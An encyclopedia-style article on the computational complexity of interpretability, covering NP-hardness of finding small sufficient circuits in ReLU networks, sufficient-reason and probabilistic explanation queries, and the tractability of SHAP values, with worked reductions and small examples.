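# The computational complexity of finding circuits and explanations in neural networks

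## Interpretability questions as computational problems

The computational complexity of interpretability is the study of how much computation it takes to answer exact questions about the inside of a trained neural network. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behavior by its internal parts, down to single neurons and the connections between them. It also draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that any algorithm needs to solve them.

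A typical interpretability question asks for the smallest set of neurons that would still give the network's original answer to a particular input if all the others were deleted. A small set would be a short description of how the network arrives at that answer. Many researchers suspect that small sets exist, because networks may carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks, and several programs already search for them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard this search is, whatever program carries it out. They first had to define exactly what a network is, what counts as a part of it, and what a correct answer would look like.

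### Networks and circuits

Their network is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons stand in successive layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant of its own, the bias. A hidden neuron, one between the input and output layers, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If x is the input vector, Wᵢ the table of weights leading into layer i, bᵢ the biases of that layer and fᵢ its function, then

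h₀ = x, and hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ).

The output layer ends in a threshold, so the network's output M(x) consists of zeros and ones. In the paper's general definition, the threshold gives 1 when the final sum is zero or more, but the main proofs use a strict threshold, which gives 1 only when the sum is above zero. They need the strict version because they construct sums that equal exactly zero when there is one neuron too few.

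A circuit C is a subset of the neurons in the network M, together with all the connections among them. It must include the input and output neurons, so only hidden neurons can be deleted, and its size is the number of neurons it contains. Deleting a neuron is equivalent to fixing its activation at zero. The circuit is sufficient for an input x if, when run on its own, it gives the same output as the full network, so that C(x) = M(x).

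Work on language models uses a wider notion of a circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits as graphs whose nodes include the outputs of MLP modules and of attention modules, which carry information between positions in a text. Adolfi and colleagues chose the plain MLP, which has no attention modules, partly because it is also a component of language models.

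A very small network illustrates most of what follows. It has one input neuron, three hidden neurons A, B and C that copy the input, and one output neuron with bias −2. A, B and C connect to the output with weights 3, 2 and 2. On input 1, the final sum is 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 5, so the network outputs 1. With A as the only hidden neuron, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is still 1. With only B, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the output changes to 0. With both B and C, the sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and the output is 1 again.

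### From a request to a query

A query is a question about a network stated as a computational problem, with a defined input and a defined output. In the paper of Adolfi and colleagues the request for a small set of neurons becomes a query named Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit:

*Input:* an MLP M, an input vector x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M.
*Output:* a circuit C in M with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or the symbol ⊥ if no such circuit exists.

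An instance of the query is one particular choice of M, x and u. The query replaces the original request for the *fewest* neurons with a budget u. Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani explain why theorists prefer budgets in *NP-complete problems*, a chapter of their algorithms textbook. It is quick to check whether a proposed solution stays within a budget, but far from clear how to check that no better solution exists. The change loses little, because an algorithm for the budgeted problem can also find the optimum by binary search, trying half the maximum, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. For a network of a million neurons, this takes about twenty runs.

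The same query comes in four versions, which differ in what the algorithm must return.

| Version | What the algorithm returns | Answer for the small network on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Yes or no: is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | Yes for u = 3, no for u = 2 |
| Search | Such a circuit, or ⊥ | For u = 3, the input neuron, A and the output neuron |
| Optimization | A sufficient circuit with as few neurons as possible | The same circuit, of size 3 |
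| Counting | The number of sufficient circuits with at most u neurons | 1 for u = 3, 4 for u = 4 |

An algorithm that solves the search, optimization or counting version of a problem can also be used to solve the decision version, which is a yes-or-no question. If the decision version is hard, the other three are hard too, so proofs usually focus on the decision version.

Queries also differ in the inputs they cover. A local query requires the circuit to agree with the network on one input or a finite list of known inputs, while a global query requires agreement on every possible input. In the small network, B alone is locally sufficient for input 0, because the circuit and the network both output 0. It is not globally sufficient, because their outputs differ on input 1.

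A "smallest" circuit can mean either a minimum-size circuit or a subset-minimal one. A minimum-size circuit has the fewest neurons of all sufficient circuits. A subset-minimal circuit is sufficient, but removing any non-empty part of it makes it insufficient. The circuit with hidden neurons B and C is subset-minimal for input 1, but it is not minimum-size, because the circuit with A alone is also sufficient and has fewer neurons.

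### Polynomial time and the patterns behind the classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it needs at most about nᶜ steps on every instance of size n, for some fixed exponent c. Doubling n multiplies this bound by a constant factor. The class P contains the decision problems that have such an algorithm, and theorists call these problems tractable. This is an idealization. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a running time proportional to n²⁰ is polynomial but useless, though the polynomial algorithms people develop in practice almost always have low constants.

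An exponential-time algorithm, by contrast, might test every subset of a network's hidden neurons. With 100 hidden neurons, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware helps little. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. They calculate that if an algorithm taking 2ⁿ steps for n variables could handle 25 variables in an hour in 1975, it could handle 31 in an hour on the computers of 1985 and 38 on those of 1995.

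Beyond P, the most convenient way to define the classes is by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" in the question.

**NP** has the pattern "there is". A decision problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The local sufficient-circuit query fits:

there is a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x).

Consider the problem of deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that matches its output on an input x. This problem is in NP because a yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check quickly, namely the circuit. The algorithm counts the circuit's neurons, runs it once on x and compares the result with the network's. Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need evidence.

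**coNP** has the pattern "for all", and here it is the "no" answers that have short evidence. Suppose somebody hands over a finished circuit C and claims that it matches the network everywhere:

for all inputs x, C(x) = M(x).

A single input on which the two differ refutes the claim. Confirming it can be harder, because a network with 30 binary inputs has more than a billion possible input vectors, and there may be no short proof that the two agree on all of them.

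**Σ₂ᵖ** (read "sigma-two-p") puts the two patterns together, "there is" followed by "for all". The global sufficient-circuit query has this form:

there is a circuit C with at most u neurons such that, for all inputs x, C(x) = M(x).

The proposed circuit no longer serves as evidence in the sense of NP, because checking it means answering a "for all" question. Alternating "there exists" and "for all" more times gives more classes, and together these classes make up the polynomial hierarchy. Arora and Barak (2009), in *Computational Complexity*, report the conjecture that all its levels are distinct, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

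**#P** (read "sharp-P" or "number-P") is the class of problems that involve counting the pieces of evidence that would pass an NP-style check, such as counting the circuits within the budget that match the network on x. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because a count above zero means that at least one does. It is probably much harder, because Seinosuke Toda proved that a computer able to obtain such counts in a single step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time.

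### Reductions, and what the results assume

Theorists have proved that the sufficient-circuit query is at least as hard as other problems, though nobody has proved outright that it lies outside P. Their proofs use reductions. A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another in polynomial time, so that a solution of the translated instance yields a solution of the original.

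Two graph problems give a short example. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Vertex Cover is the problem of finding at most b vertices that together touch every edge. Independent Set is the problem of finding at least g vertices with no edge between any two of them. A set of vertices touches every edge exactly when no edge joins two vertices outside it, that is, when the vertices outside it form an independent set. So a graph with n vertices has a cover of size b exactly when it has an independent set of size n − b. A fast program for Independent Set can therefore solve Vertex Cover if it is run on the same graph with g = n − b.

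To show that circuit finding is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into circuit finding. The reverse translation is an easy mistake to make, and it would not show that circuit finding is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts how Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered that NP-complete problems exist. SAT is the standard example. Because reductions can be chained, reducing any known NP-hard problem to a new problem proves that the new one is NP-hard too. The terms coNP-complete, Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete are defined in the same way for their own classes, except that reductions between counting problems should preserve the number of solutions.

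These hardness results depend on conjectures. If P = NP, every NP-hard problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The global query would have one too, because the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P (Bun 2023, *PH via oracles, alternation*). Hardness results for networks in which some quantity, such as the number of layers, stays small depend on a separate conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Most theorists believe P ≠ NP, but it remains unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that the classes VP and VNP differ. Neither proof settles P versus NP. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the logic of Anthropic's proof had passed a computer check, but no human mathematician had examined it.

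Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An exponential-time algorithm that took 1.01ⁿ steps, for example, would need only about 21,000 steps at n = 1,000.

### Worst-case hardness

These definitions use a strict standard of efficiency. Under the working definition in Wayne (2001), *NP-Completeness*, which goes back to Jack Edmonds in 1962, an efficient algorithm takes polynomial time on *all* inputs, and an inefficient one takes exponential time on *some*. A proof that a query is NP-hard therefore shows that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every instance. It does not show that any particular network is hard to interpret, because for any one network a trivial program prints the right circuit, and the only difficulty is knowing which program that is. The definition also does not determine how common the hard instances are, or whether they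 occur in networks trained on real data.

Hard problems often contain families of easy instances. SAT can be solved in linear time when every clause (a group of conditions joined by "or") contains two conditions, but it becomes NP-hard when clauses may contain three. The local circuit query is also easy for networks with one hidden layer and one output neuron. For a fixed input x, each hidden neuron adds the same amount to the final sum whichever other hidden neurons remain, because the input neurons must stay. If the network outputs 1, the best set of k hidden neurons is the k with the largest contributions, so an algorithm can sort the neurons by contribution and try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the network outputs 0, the algorithm starts from the smallest contribution instead. On the small network, this method picks A immediately. The method fails when there is a second hidden layer, because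 a neuron's contribution then depends on which neurons in earlier layers remain.

The sorting method also shows that an exponential number of possible circuits does not by itself make circuit finding hard, since the one-hidden-layer case has exponentially many too. The classic example of an easy problem with this many candidates is the minimum spanning tree, where the task is to connect n towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of a cable between each pair. The cheapest network never needs a loop, so it is a tree, and there are nⁿ⁻² candidate trees: 16 for four towns, 100 million for ten, and about 2.6 × 10²³ for twenty. A simple procedure finds the best one in little more than the time needed to sort the cables by price. It goes through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and lays each one unless it would close a loop.

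An exchange argument shows why this works. Suppose the procedure is about to lay a cable e, and some cheapest tree contains every cable laid so far but not e. Adding e to that tree closes a loop. One end of e and any towns already connected to it by laid cables form a group. Since e leads out of this group, the rest of the loop must lead back in through some other cable f that the procedure has not laid. Cable f closes no loop with the laid cables, so if it were cheaper than e, the procedure would have laid it earlier. Cable f therefore costs at least as much as e, and replacing it with e gives a tree that costs no more. Some cheapest tree thus still contains every cable laid, including e, so the procedure never has to undo a choice.

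A small change in the requirements removes this property. If the cable can't branch and must run through the towns one after another, the task becomes a version of the travelling salesman problem. Dasgupta and colleagues report that nearly a century of effort has produced no known polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. Circuits also lack the property. Removing unneeded cables from a connected network, in any order, always leaves n − 1 cables, but removing unneeded neurons from the small network can leave either A alone or B and C, depending on which neuron is removed first.

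## Finding the input features that fix a decision

Researchers had asked which input features suffice for a network's answer before Adolfi and colleagues asked the same about its neurons. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two features are enough to fix the decision, whatever the rest of the paper is like.

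A set S of input features is a sufficient reason for a decision M(x) if the model outputs M(x) on every input that agrees with x on S, whatever values the other features take. Each such input is called a completion of S. The features here take only the values 0 and 1.

### An example with three features

Take the function f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at the input (1,1,1), where its output is 1.

| Features held at 1 | Completions | Share with output 1 | Sufficient reason? |
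|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5/8 | No |
| x₁ | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| x₂ | 4 | 3/4 | No |
| x₃ | 4 | 3/4 | No |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The set {x₁} is a minimum-size sufficient reason, because the empty set is not sufficient. The set {x₂, x₃} is larger but subset-minimal, since neither x₂ nor x₃ is sufficient alone. An algorithm that starts from all three features and drops features as long as the rest remain sufficient will end at {x₂, x₃} if it drops x₁ first. The same problem arises when dropping neurons from the small network in the previous section.

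Sufficient reasons also depend on the input. At (0,0,0) the output is 0, and the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Logicians call such reasons prime implicants, and some papers call them abductive explanations.

### Four queries on three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues compared the following queries:

- *Minimum change required:* can a change to at most k features of x alter the output? For f at (1,1,1) the answer is no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2, because x₁ and one of the other features must both become 0.
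- *Minimum sufficient reason:* does x have a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- *Check sufficient reason:* is a given set of features a sufficient reason for x?
- *Count completions:* if some features have fixed values, how many completions have output 1? For f with nothing fixed, the answer is 5.

They asked these queries about three kinds of model: perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams, and MLPs with ReLU neurons. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the features plus a bias is at least zero. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams.

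The function f can be written in all three formats. Its perceptron has weights 2, 1 and 1 and bias −2. Its decision diagram tests x₁ and outputs 1 if x₁ = 1; otherwise it tests x₂ and, if necessary, x₃.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
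| Count completions | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three queries are easy for perceptrons because each feature contributes to the sum independently of the others. Suppose the output is 1. Each free feature can lower the sum by a certain amount, and the worst completion lowers it by the total of these amounts. To find a minimum-size sufficient reason, an algorithm fixes features in order of how much they could lower the sum, largest first, until even the worst completion leaves the sum at zero or more. For f at (1,1,1), it fixes x₁ and then stops, because the worst remaining sum is 2 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 0.

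In a decision diagram, checking a set of features is also quick. The algorithm deletes every branch that contradicts the fixed values and checks whether all the leaves it can still reach have the same label. But Barceló and colleagues proved that choosing the set is NP-hard, even for decision trees.

The hardness proofs for MLPs use ReLU neurons as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT x, and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes the AND of n inputs. Combining NOT and AND gives OR. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore convert any logical formula into an MLP that computes it, so questions that are hard to answer about formulas are also hard to answer about MLPs.

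The minimum change required query has the shortest proof of this kind. Each vertex of a graph becomes a feature, and the formula is true exactly when every edge has at least one end equal to 1. If the graph has any edges, the formula is false on the all-zeros input. Changing a set of features makes it true exactly when the corresponding vertices touch every edge, so a fast algorithm for deciding whether at most k changes are enough would also solve Vertex Cover quickly.

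### Why the MLP case reaches Σ₂ᵖ

Written out in full, the query about minimum sufficient reasons has both patterns in it:

there is a set S of at most k features such that, for all completions y of S, M(y) = M(x).

The local sufficient-circuit query is in NP because one run on x is enough to check a proposed circuit. A sufficient reason also explains the decision on one input, but checking it involves every input that shares the chosen features. With 100 binary features, 10 of them fixed, there are 2⁹⁰ such inputs. For an MLP, this check is coNP-complete, and no general shortcut is known.

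Membership in Σ₂ᵖ doesn't show that a problem is hard, since the perceptron version also fits the Σ₂ᵖ pattern and is easy. To prove hardness, Barceló and colleagues started from Shortest Implicant Core, which Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Its input is a formula made of terms joined by OR, where each term is a group of conditions joined by AND. The problem is to decide whether at most k conditions from the last term can force the whole formula to be true.

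The obvious translation, which turns the formula into an MLP and picks an input that satisfies the last term, can give the wrong answer. The last term of f is x₂ AND x₃, and neither condition alone is enough to make f true, so the answer to Shortest Implicant Core for k = 1 is no. But the answer for the network at (1,1,1) is yes, because {x₁} is a sufficient reason of size 1, even though x₁ is not in the last term.

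The repair is to make such outside variables too expensive to use. The translation makes k + 1 copies of every variable that is missing from the last term, and requires all k + 1 versions of the formula to hold at once. For f and k = 1 this gives

(x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)) AND (x₁′ OR (x₂ AND x₃)).

Fixing x₁ is no longer enough, because x₁′ might be 0. In general, k features can't include copied variables from all k + 1 versions, so at least one version has none of its copied variables fixed. The features that force that version to be true must all come from the last term. They also force the original formula to be true, which answers the original question.

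### One hidden layer is enough for hardness

A network that simulates a formula needs several layers of gates, and Barceló and colleagues note that their hardness results for MLPs hold even for a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues showed hardness with a single hidden layer, using Clique, the NP-hard problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another.

Their network has one input neuron for each vertex and one hidden neuron for each edge. The hidden neuron for the edge between u and v computes max(0, xᵤ + xᵥ − 1), so it outputs 1 only if both ends are 1. The output neuron gives 1 when at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among k vertices. The input x is all ones. (A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges has no clique of size k, so it needs no network.)

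Suppose the graph has four vertices a, b, c and d, with edges ab, ac, bc and cd, and let k = 3. Holding a, b and c at 1 activates the neurons for edges ab, ac and bc, so the output is 1 whatever d is. Holding b, c and d at 1 doesn't fix the output, because setting a to 0 leaves only the neurons for bc and cd active and changes the output to 0.

The same reasoning works for every graph. When the fixed vertices form a clique, they activate enough edge neurons by themselves, and the free inputs can only activate more. Conversely, if a set of k features is a sufficient reason, the output must stay at 1 when all free features are 0. Then only the neurons for edges inside the set are active, and there are k(k − 1)/2 of them only if every pair of vertices in the set is joined.

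With no hidden layer, the network is a perceptron and sorting solves the problem, but adding one hidden layer makes it NP-hard. The sorting method of the previous section still finds the smallest sufficient *circuit* for one input in a network with one hidden layer. It does not carry over to input features because, when they vary, one feature can affect many hidden neurons, and its effect on each depends on the other features.

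In another respect the new result is weaker than the old one, since it proves only NP-hardness, not Σ₂ᵖ-hardness. The network in the proof could not establish the stronger result because none of its weights is negative. Setting every feature outside a proposed set to zero is therefore always the worst case, so a single run checks the set, and all of the hardness comes from choosing it.

### Fixing the output with high probability

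Exact sufficient reasons can be too long to be useful. According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), formal explanations are often too large for people to understand. One remedy is to require the chosen features to fix the output for most settings of the remaining features instead of all of them.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant if

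P(M(y) = M(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The table for f lists these probabilities in its third column. At δ = 0.75 the set {x₂} is δ-relevant, and at δ = 0.6 the empty set is.

The weaker requirement leaves the problem at least as hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for any δ of at least 1/2 and below 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for a class called NP^PP. PP is a class of problems with the pattern "for most", and its standard example is deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. NP^PP combines this with the pattern "there is", so its problems have the form "there is a choice such that most cases pass". By Toda's theorem on counting, NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ.

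The increase comes from the checking step. When δ = 1, one completion with the wrong output refutes a proposed set, so checking is in coNP. When δ = 0.75, one wrong completion is not enough to refute the set, so the algorithm has to determine whether more than a quarter of all completions are wrong.

The proof starts from the problem of whether some assignment to the first k variables of a formula makes it true for most assignments to the rest. That problem allows any values for the first k variables, but a δ-relevant set can only hold features at the values they already have in x. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore duplicate each of the k variables and give one copy the value 0 in x and the other the value 1, so that choosing a value becomes choosing which copy to hold. When two copies of a variable disagree, an extra random bit makes the output equally likely to be true or false, so those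 cases don't affect which output is in the majority.

The counting part of this hardness depends on exact thresholds, which few users need. If either answer is acceptable when the true probability lies between δ − γ and δ, an algorithm can check a set by sampling completions at random. Taking 2 ln 3/γ² samples (rounded up) keeps the chance of error to at most one third. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 runs of the model, regardless of the number of features. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that choosing the set is still NP-hard under this relaxation, and that its size is also hard to approximate.

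They stress that this is a worst-case analysis, and in a companion paper they present a heuristic that was better than widely used comparable methods at finding small relevant sets for image classifiers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* likewise reports that approximate subset-minimal explanations with a probability guarantee are practical to compute for some families of classifiers.

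### Shapley values

Many practitioners want a score for each feature instead of a set. The most common scores are SHAP values, which use an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The features are revealed one at a time, and each is credited with the change in v that it causes, averaged over all possible orders. For n features, feature i receives

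φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i. For f at (1,1,1), with independent features that are each 1 half of the time, x₁ gets 5/24 and x₂ and x₃ get 2/24 each. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the actual output 1 and the expected output 5/8.

Summing over exponentially many sets doesn't by itself make the scores hard to compute. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output. One direction follows from the total just mentioned, because subtracting all the scores from the actual output leaves the expected output.

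The other direction needs a trick. To score one feature, set it to 1 in the model and then to 0, which gives two models on the n remaining features. For either of these, call it G, let v_k be the total of the expected outputs over all ways of holding k features at 1. These totals v₀, …, vₙ are all that the formula requires. If pⱼ is the probability that feature j is 1, raise it to (pⱼ + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z, and write E_z for the expected output under the new probabilities. Then

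v₀ + z v₁ + … + zⁿ vₙ = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z[G].

(For f itself with z = 1, both sides are 57/8.) Computing E_z for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations in n + 1 unknowns. These equations have exactly one solution, so we can compute n + 1 expected values instead of summing over 2ⁿ sets.

Exact SHAP values therefore take polynomial time to compute for linear regression and decision trees with independent features, but are #P-hard for logistic regression and for networks with sigmoid activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU. If every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a classifier's expected output is its number of completions with output 1 divided by 2ⁿ. By the same result, computing SHAP values and counting completions, one of the queries of Barceló and colleagues, are then equally hard.

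The definition of v(S) matters when features are dependent, as real features usually are. Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. Interventional SHAP draws them independently of the known ones, and baseline SHAP copies them from one fixed reference input. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing conditional SHAP is #P-hard for the distribution of a finite dataset. They concluded that TreeSHAP, a popular polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees, cannot be repaired to compute it exactly.

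Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that TreeSHAP typically computes the interventional version of SHAP. They proved that the interventional and baseline versions take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number, even when the features depend on one another through a hidden Markov model (a chain of unobserved states that generates the data). They also proved hardness for tree ensembles that classify by vote and for several kinds of neural network. For those networks, even baseline SHAP, the simplest version, is hard to compute.

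### Whether a complexity class measures interpretability

Barceló and colleagues proposed using such results as a formal measure of interpretability. They call one class of models strictly more "c-interpretable" than another for a given query if the query is in some complexity class for the first and hard for a strictly larger class for the second. By this measure, and under the usual conjectures, decision diagrams are more interpretable than MLPs for minimum change, minimum sufficient reasons and counting. Perceptrons are more interpretable than MLPs for the first two queries and equally interpretable for counting. Using parameterized methods, Barceló and colleagues also found that shallow MLPs are more interpretable than much deeper ones for minimum change.

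These rankings match the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to understand than neural networks, but Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the queries one picks. For example, perceptrons are more interpretable than decision diagrams for minimum sufficient reasons and less interpretable for counting. Perceptrons and MLPs tie on counting partly because the measure requires exact numbers. Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for perceptrons, but that none can for MLPs under standard assumptions.

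A more serious objection is that a complexity class describes how the work grows over an infinite family of models, while a user has one model. Small instances of a hard problem can be easy. A brute-force search for a minimum-size sufficient reason tries every set of fixed features with every completion. This takes 3ⁿ runs of the model for n binary features, because each feature is either fixed, free and set to 0, or free and set to 1. Ten features take 59,049 runs. Adolfi and colleagues observe that the running time is exponential only in the number of inputs, so the search can be practical for a large network with few inputs.

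A model can be hard to understand even if it belongs to a class whose explanations are easy to compute. Consider a perceptron that outputs 1 when at least half of its million features are 1. At the all-ones input, an algorithm can quickly find a minimum-size sufficient reason, but that reason contains 500,000 features and nobody would learn much from it. Barceló and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to produce an explanation, rather than how hard it is to understand, and they don't claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability.

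The measure also applies to a model's format, not to the function it computes. A function has the same sufficient reasons whether it is written as a perceptron or as an MLP, but the query is in P for perceptrons and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for MLPs. The query is harder for MLPs because an algorithm for all MLPs must also handle functions that no perceptron can express. A result about a class of models is therefore best read as evidence about which general-purpose explanation tools can exist for that class.

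## Why finding a small sufficient circuit is NP-hard

The hardness proof for circuits also starts from Clique, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that all have edges to one another. The proof about input features represents the vertices as input neurons, because the task is to choose features. A circuit has to keep every input neuron, so the proof for circuits represents the vertices as hidden neurons instead.

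The decision version of Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit is to determine whether the network M has a circuit of at most u neurons, counting the input and output neurons, that gives M's output on x. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete.

### Checking a proposed circuit

The problem is in NP because one run on x is enough to check a proposed circuit. The run uses each weight at most once, so the number of multiplications and additions grows at most linearly with the number of weights.

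The numbers these networks compute stay short enough to handle, because their length is polynomial in the size of the network's description. The weights are rational numbers, and multiplying two fractions gives a fraction with more digits, but each layer adds only about as many digits as it takes to write down that layer's weights and biases.

If no circuit fits the budget, nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would prove it in every case.

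### From a graph to a network

The reduction translates a graph and a number k into a network with four layers.

| Layer | Neurons | Incoming connections of weight 1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One | None | None |
| Vertex | One per vertex | From the input neuron | 0 |
| Edge | One per edge | From the two vertices that the edge joins | −1 |
| Output | One | From every edge neuron | −(k(k−1)/2 − 1) |

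All other connections have weight 0, and the input is the number 1. Every vertex neuron in a circuit therefore outputs 1. An edge neuron outputs max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if the circuit also contains both of its vertex neurons. Otherwise it outputs 0, because max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 if one is missing and max(0, −1) = 0 if both are.

The output neuron adds up the active edge neurons and outputs 1 only if the sum plus its bias is above zero. This happens when at least k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active, the number of pairs among k vertices. The budget is

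u = k + k(k−1)/2 + 2,

which leaves room for k vertex neurons, one edge neuron for each pair of them, the input neuron and the output neuron. The translation is quick, because a graph with 100 vertices has at most 4,950 edges and so gives a network of at most 5,052 neurons.

For k = 3, the output bias is −2 and the budget is 8 neurons. A graph with vertices a, b, c and d and edges ab, bc, ca and cd gives a network of 10 neurons. The full network has four active edge neurons, so its final sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and it outputs 1. The circuit for the triangle contains the vertex neurons a, b and c, the edge neurons ab, bc and ca, and the input and output neurons, which is exactly the 8 neurons allowed. Its final sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so it also outputs 1.

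Now replace the edge ca with da, so that ab, bc, cd and da form a four-cycle. The network still has 10 neurons and outputs 1, but the graph no longer contains a triangle. Any three edges of the four-cycle touch all four vertices, so a circuit with three active edge neurons also needs four vertex neurons. The smallest sufficient circuit has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 neurons, one more than the budget allows.

The output bias works only because the threshold is strict. If the output neuron also gave 1 for a sum of exactly zero, two active edge neurons would be enough. The edges ab and bc touch only three vertices, so the four-cycle would have a sufficient circuit of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 neurons, and the answer would wrongly be yes. With a non-strict threshold, an output bias of −k(k−1)/2 gives the correct answers.

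### Why the translation is correct

The proof has to show that the graph has a clique of size k exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit within the budget. Assume k is at least 2 and the graph has at least k(k−1)/2 edges, so the full network outputs 1.

Suppose first that the graph has a clique of size k. We can build a circuit from the clique's k vertex neurons, the edge neurons for all pairs of them, and the input and output neurons. This circuit has exactly u neurons. All k(k−1)/2 of its edge neurons are active, so it outputs 1, as the network does.

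Conversely, any sufficient circuit with at most u neurons gives a clique of size k. The circuit outputs 1, so at least k(k−1)/2 of its edge neurons are active. Since these and the input and output neurons count toward u, the circuit can have at most k vertex neurons. An edge neuron is active only if the circuit contains the vertex neurons for both of its ends. Because k vertices have exactly k(k−1)/2 pairs and fewer vertices have fewer pairs, the circuit must contain exactly k vertex neurons, and the graph must have an edge between every two of the corresponding vertices.

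The translation must treat graphs with fewer than k(k−1)/2 edges separately. Take a graph with only the edges ab and bc, and again let k = 3. The full network's final sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so it outputs 0. A circuit with only the input and output neurons also outputs 0, so a sufficient circuit of size 2 exists although the graph has no triangle. The printed proof does not treat these graphs separately, but this is easy to fix. Such a graph has too few edges to contain a clique of size k, so the translation can count the edges first and, if there are too few, produce the four-cycle network with budget 8, for which the answer is no.

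In their appendix, Adolfi and colleagues prove the theorem for a version of the query that also limits the circuit's depth and width. The counting argument above works without those limits. They use another reduction, from Vertex Cover, for their approximation results.

A fast program for finding circuits would thus also find cliques quickly, because the vertex neurons in the circuit it returns correspond to the members of the clique.

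### Where the difficulty comes from

The input contributes nothing to the difficulty. It is the number 1 for every graph, and all the information about the graph is in the weights. One could even disconnect the input neuron and give each vertex neuron a bias of 1. The network would then output 1 whatever its input, and anyone could describe its behavior in a sentence, but finding its smallest sufficient circuit would be just as hard. (A circuit that matched this network on one input would match it on all of them, so the global version of the query is NP-hard too.)

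The hard part is choosing which vertex neurons to keep. After that, the best edge neurons are easy to find, because only those with both ends in the chosen set can be active. With 100 vertices and k = 20, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible choices. Unlike for the minimum spanning tree problem, no fast algorithm is known for this one, and one that worked for every graph would also solve Clique quickly.

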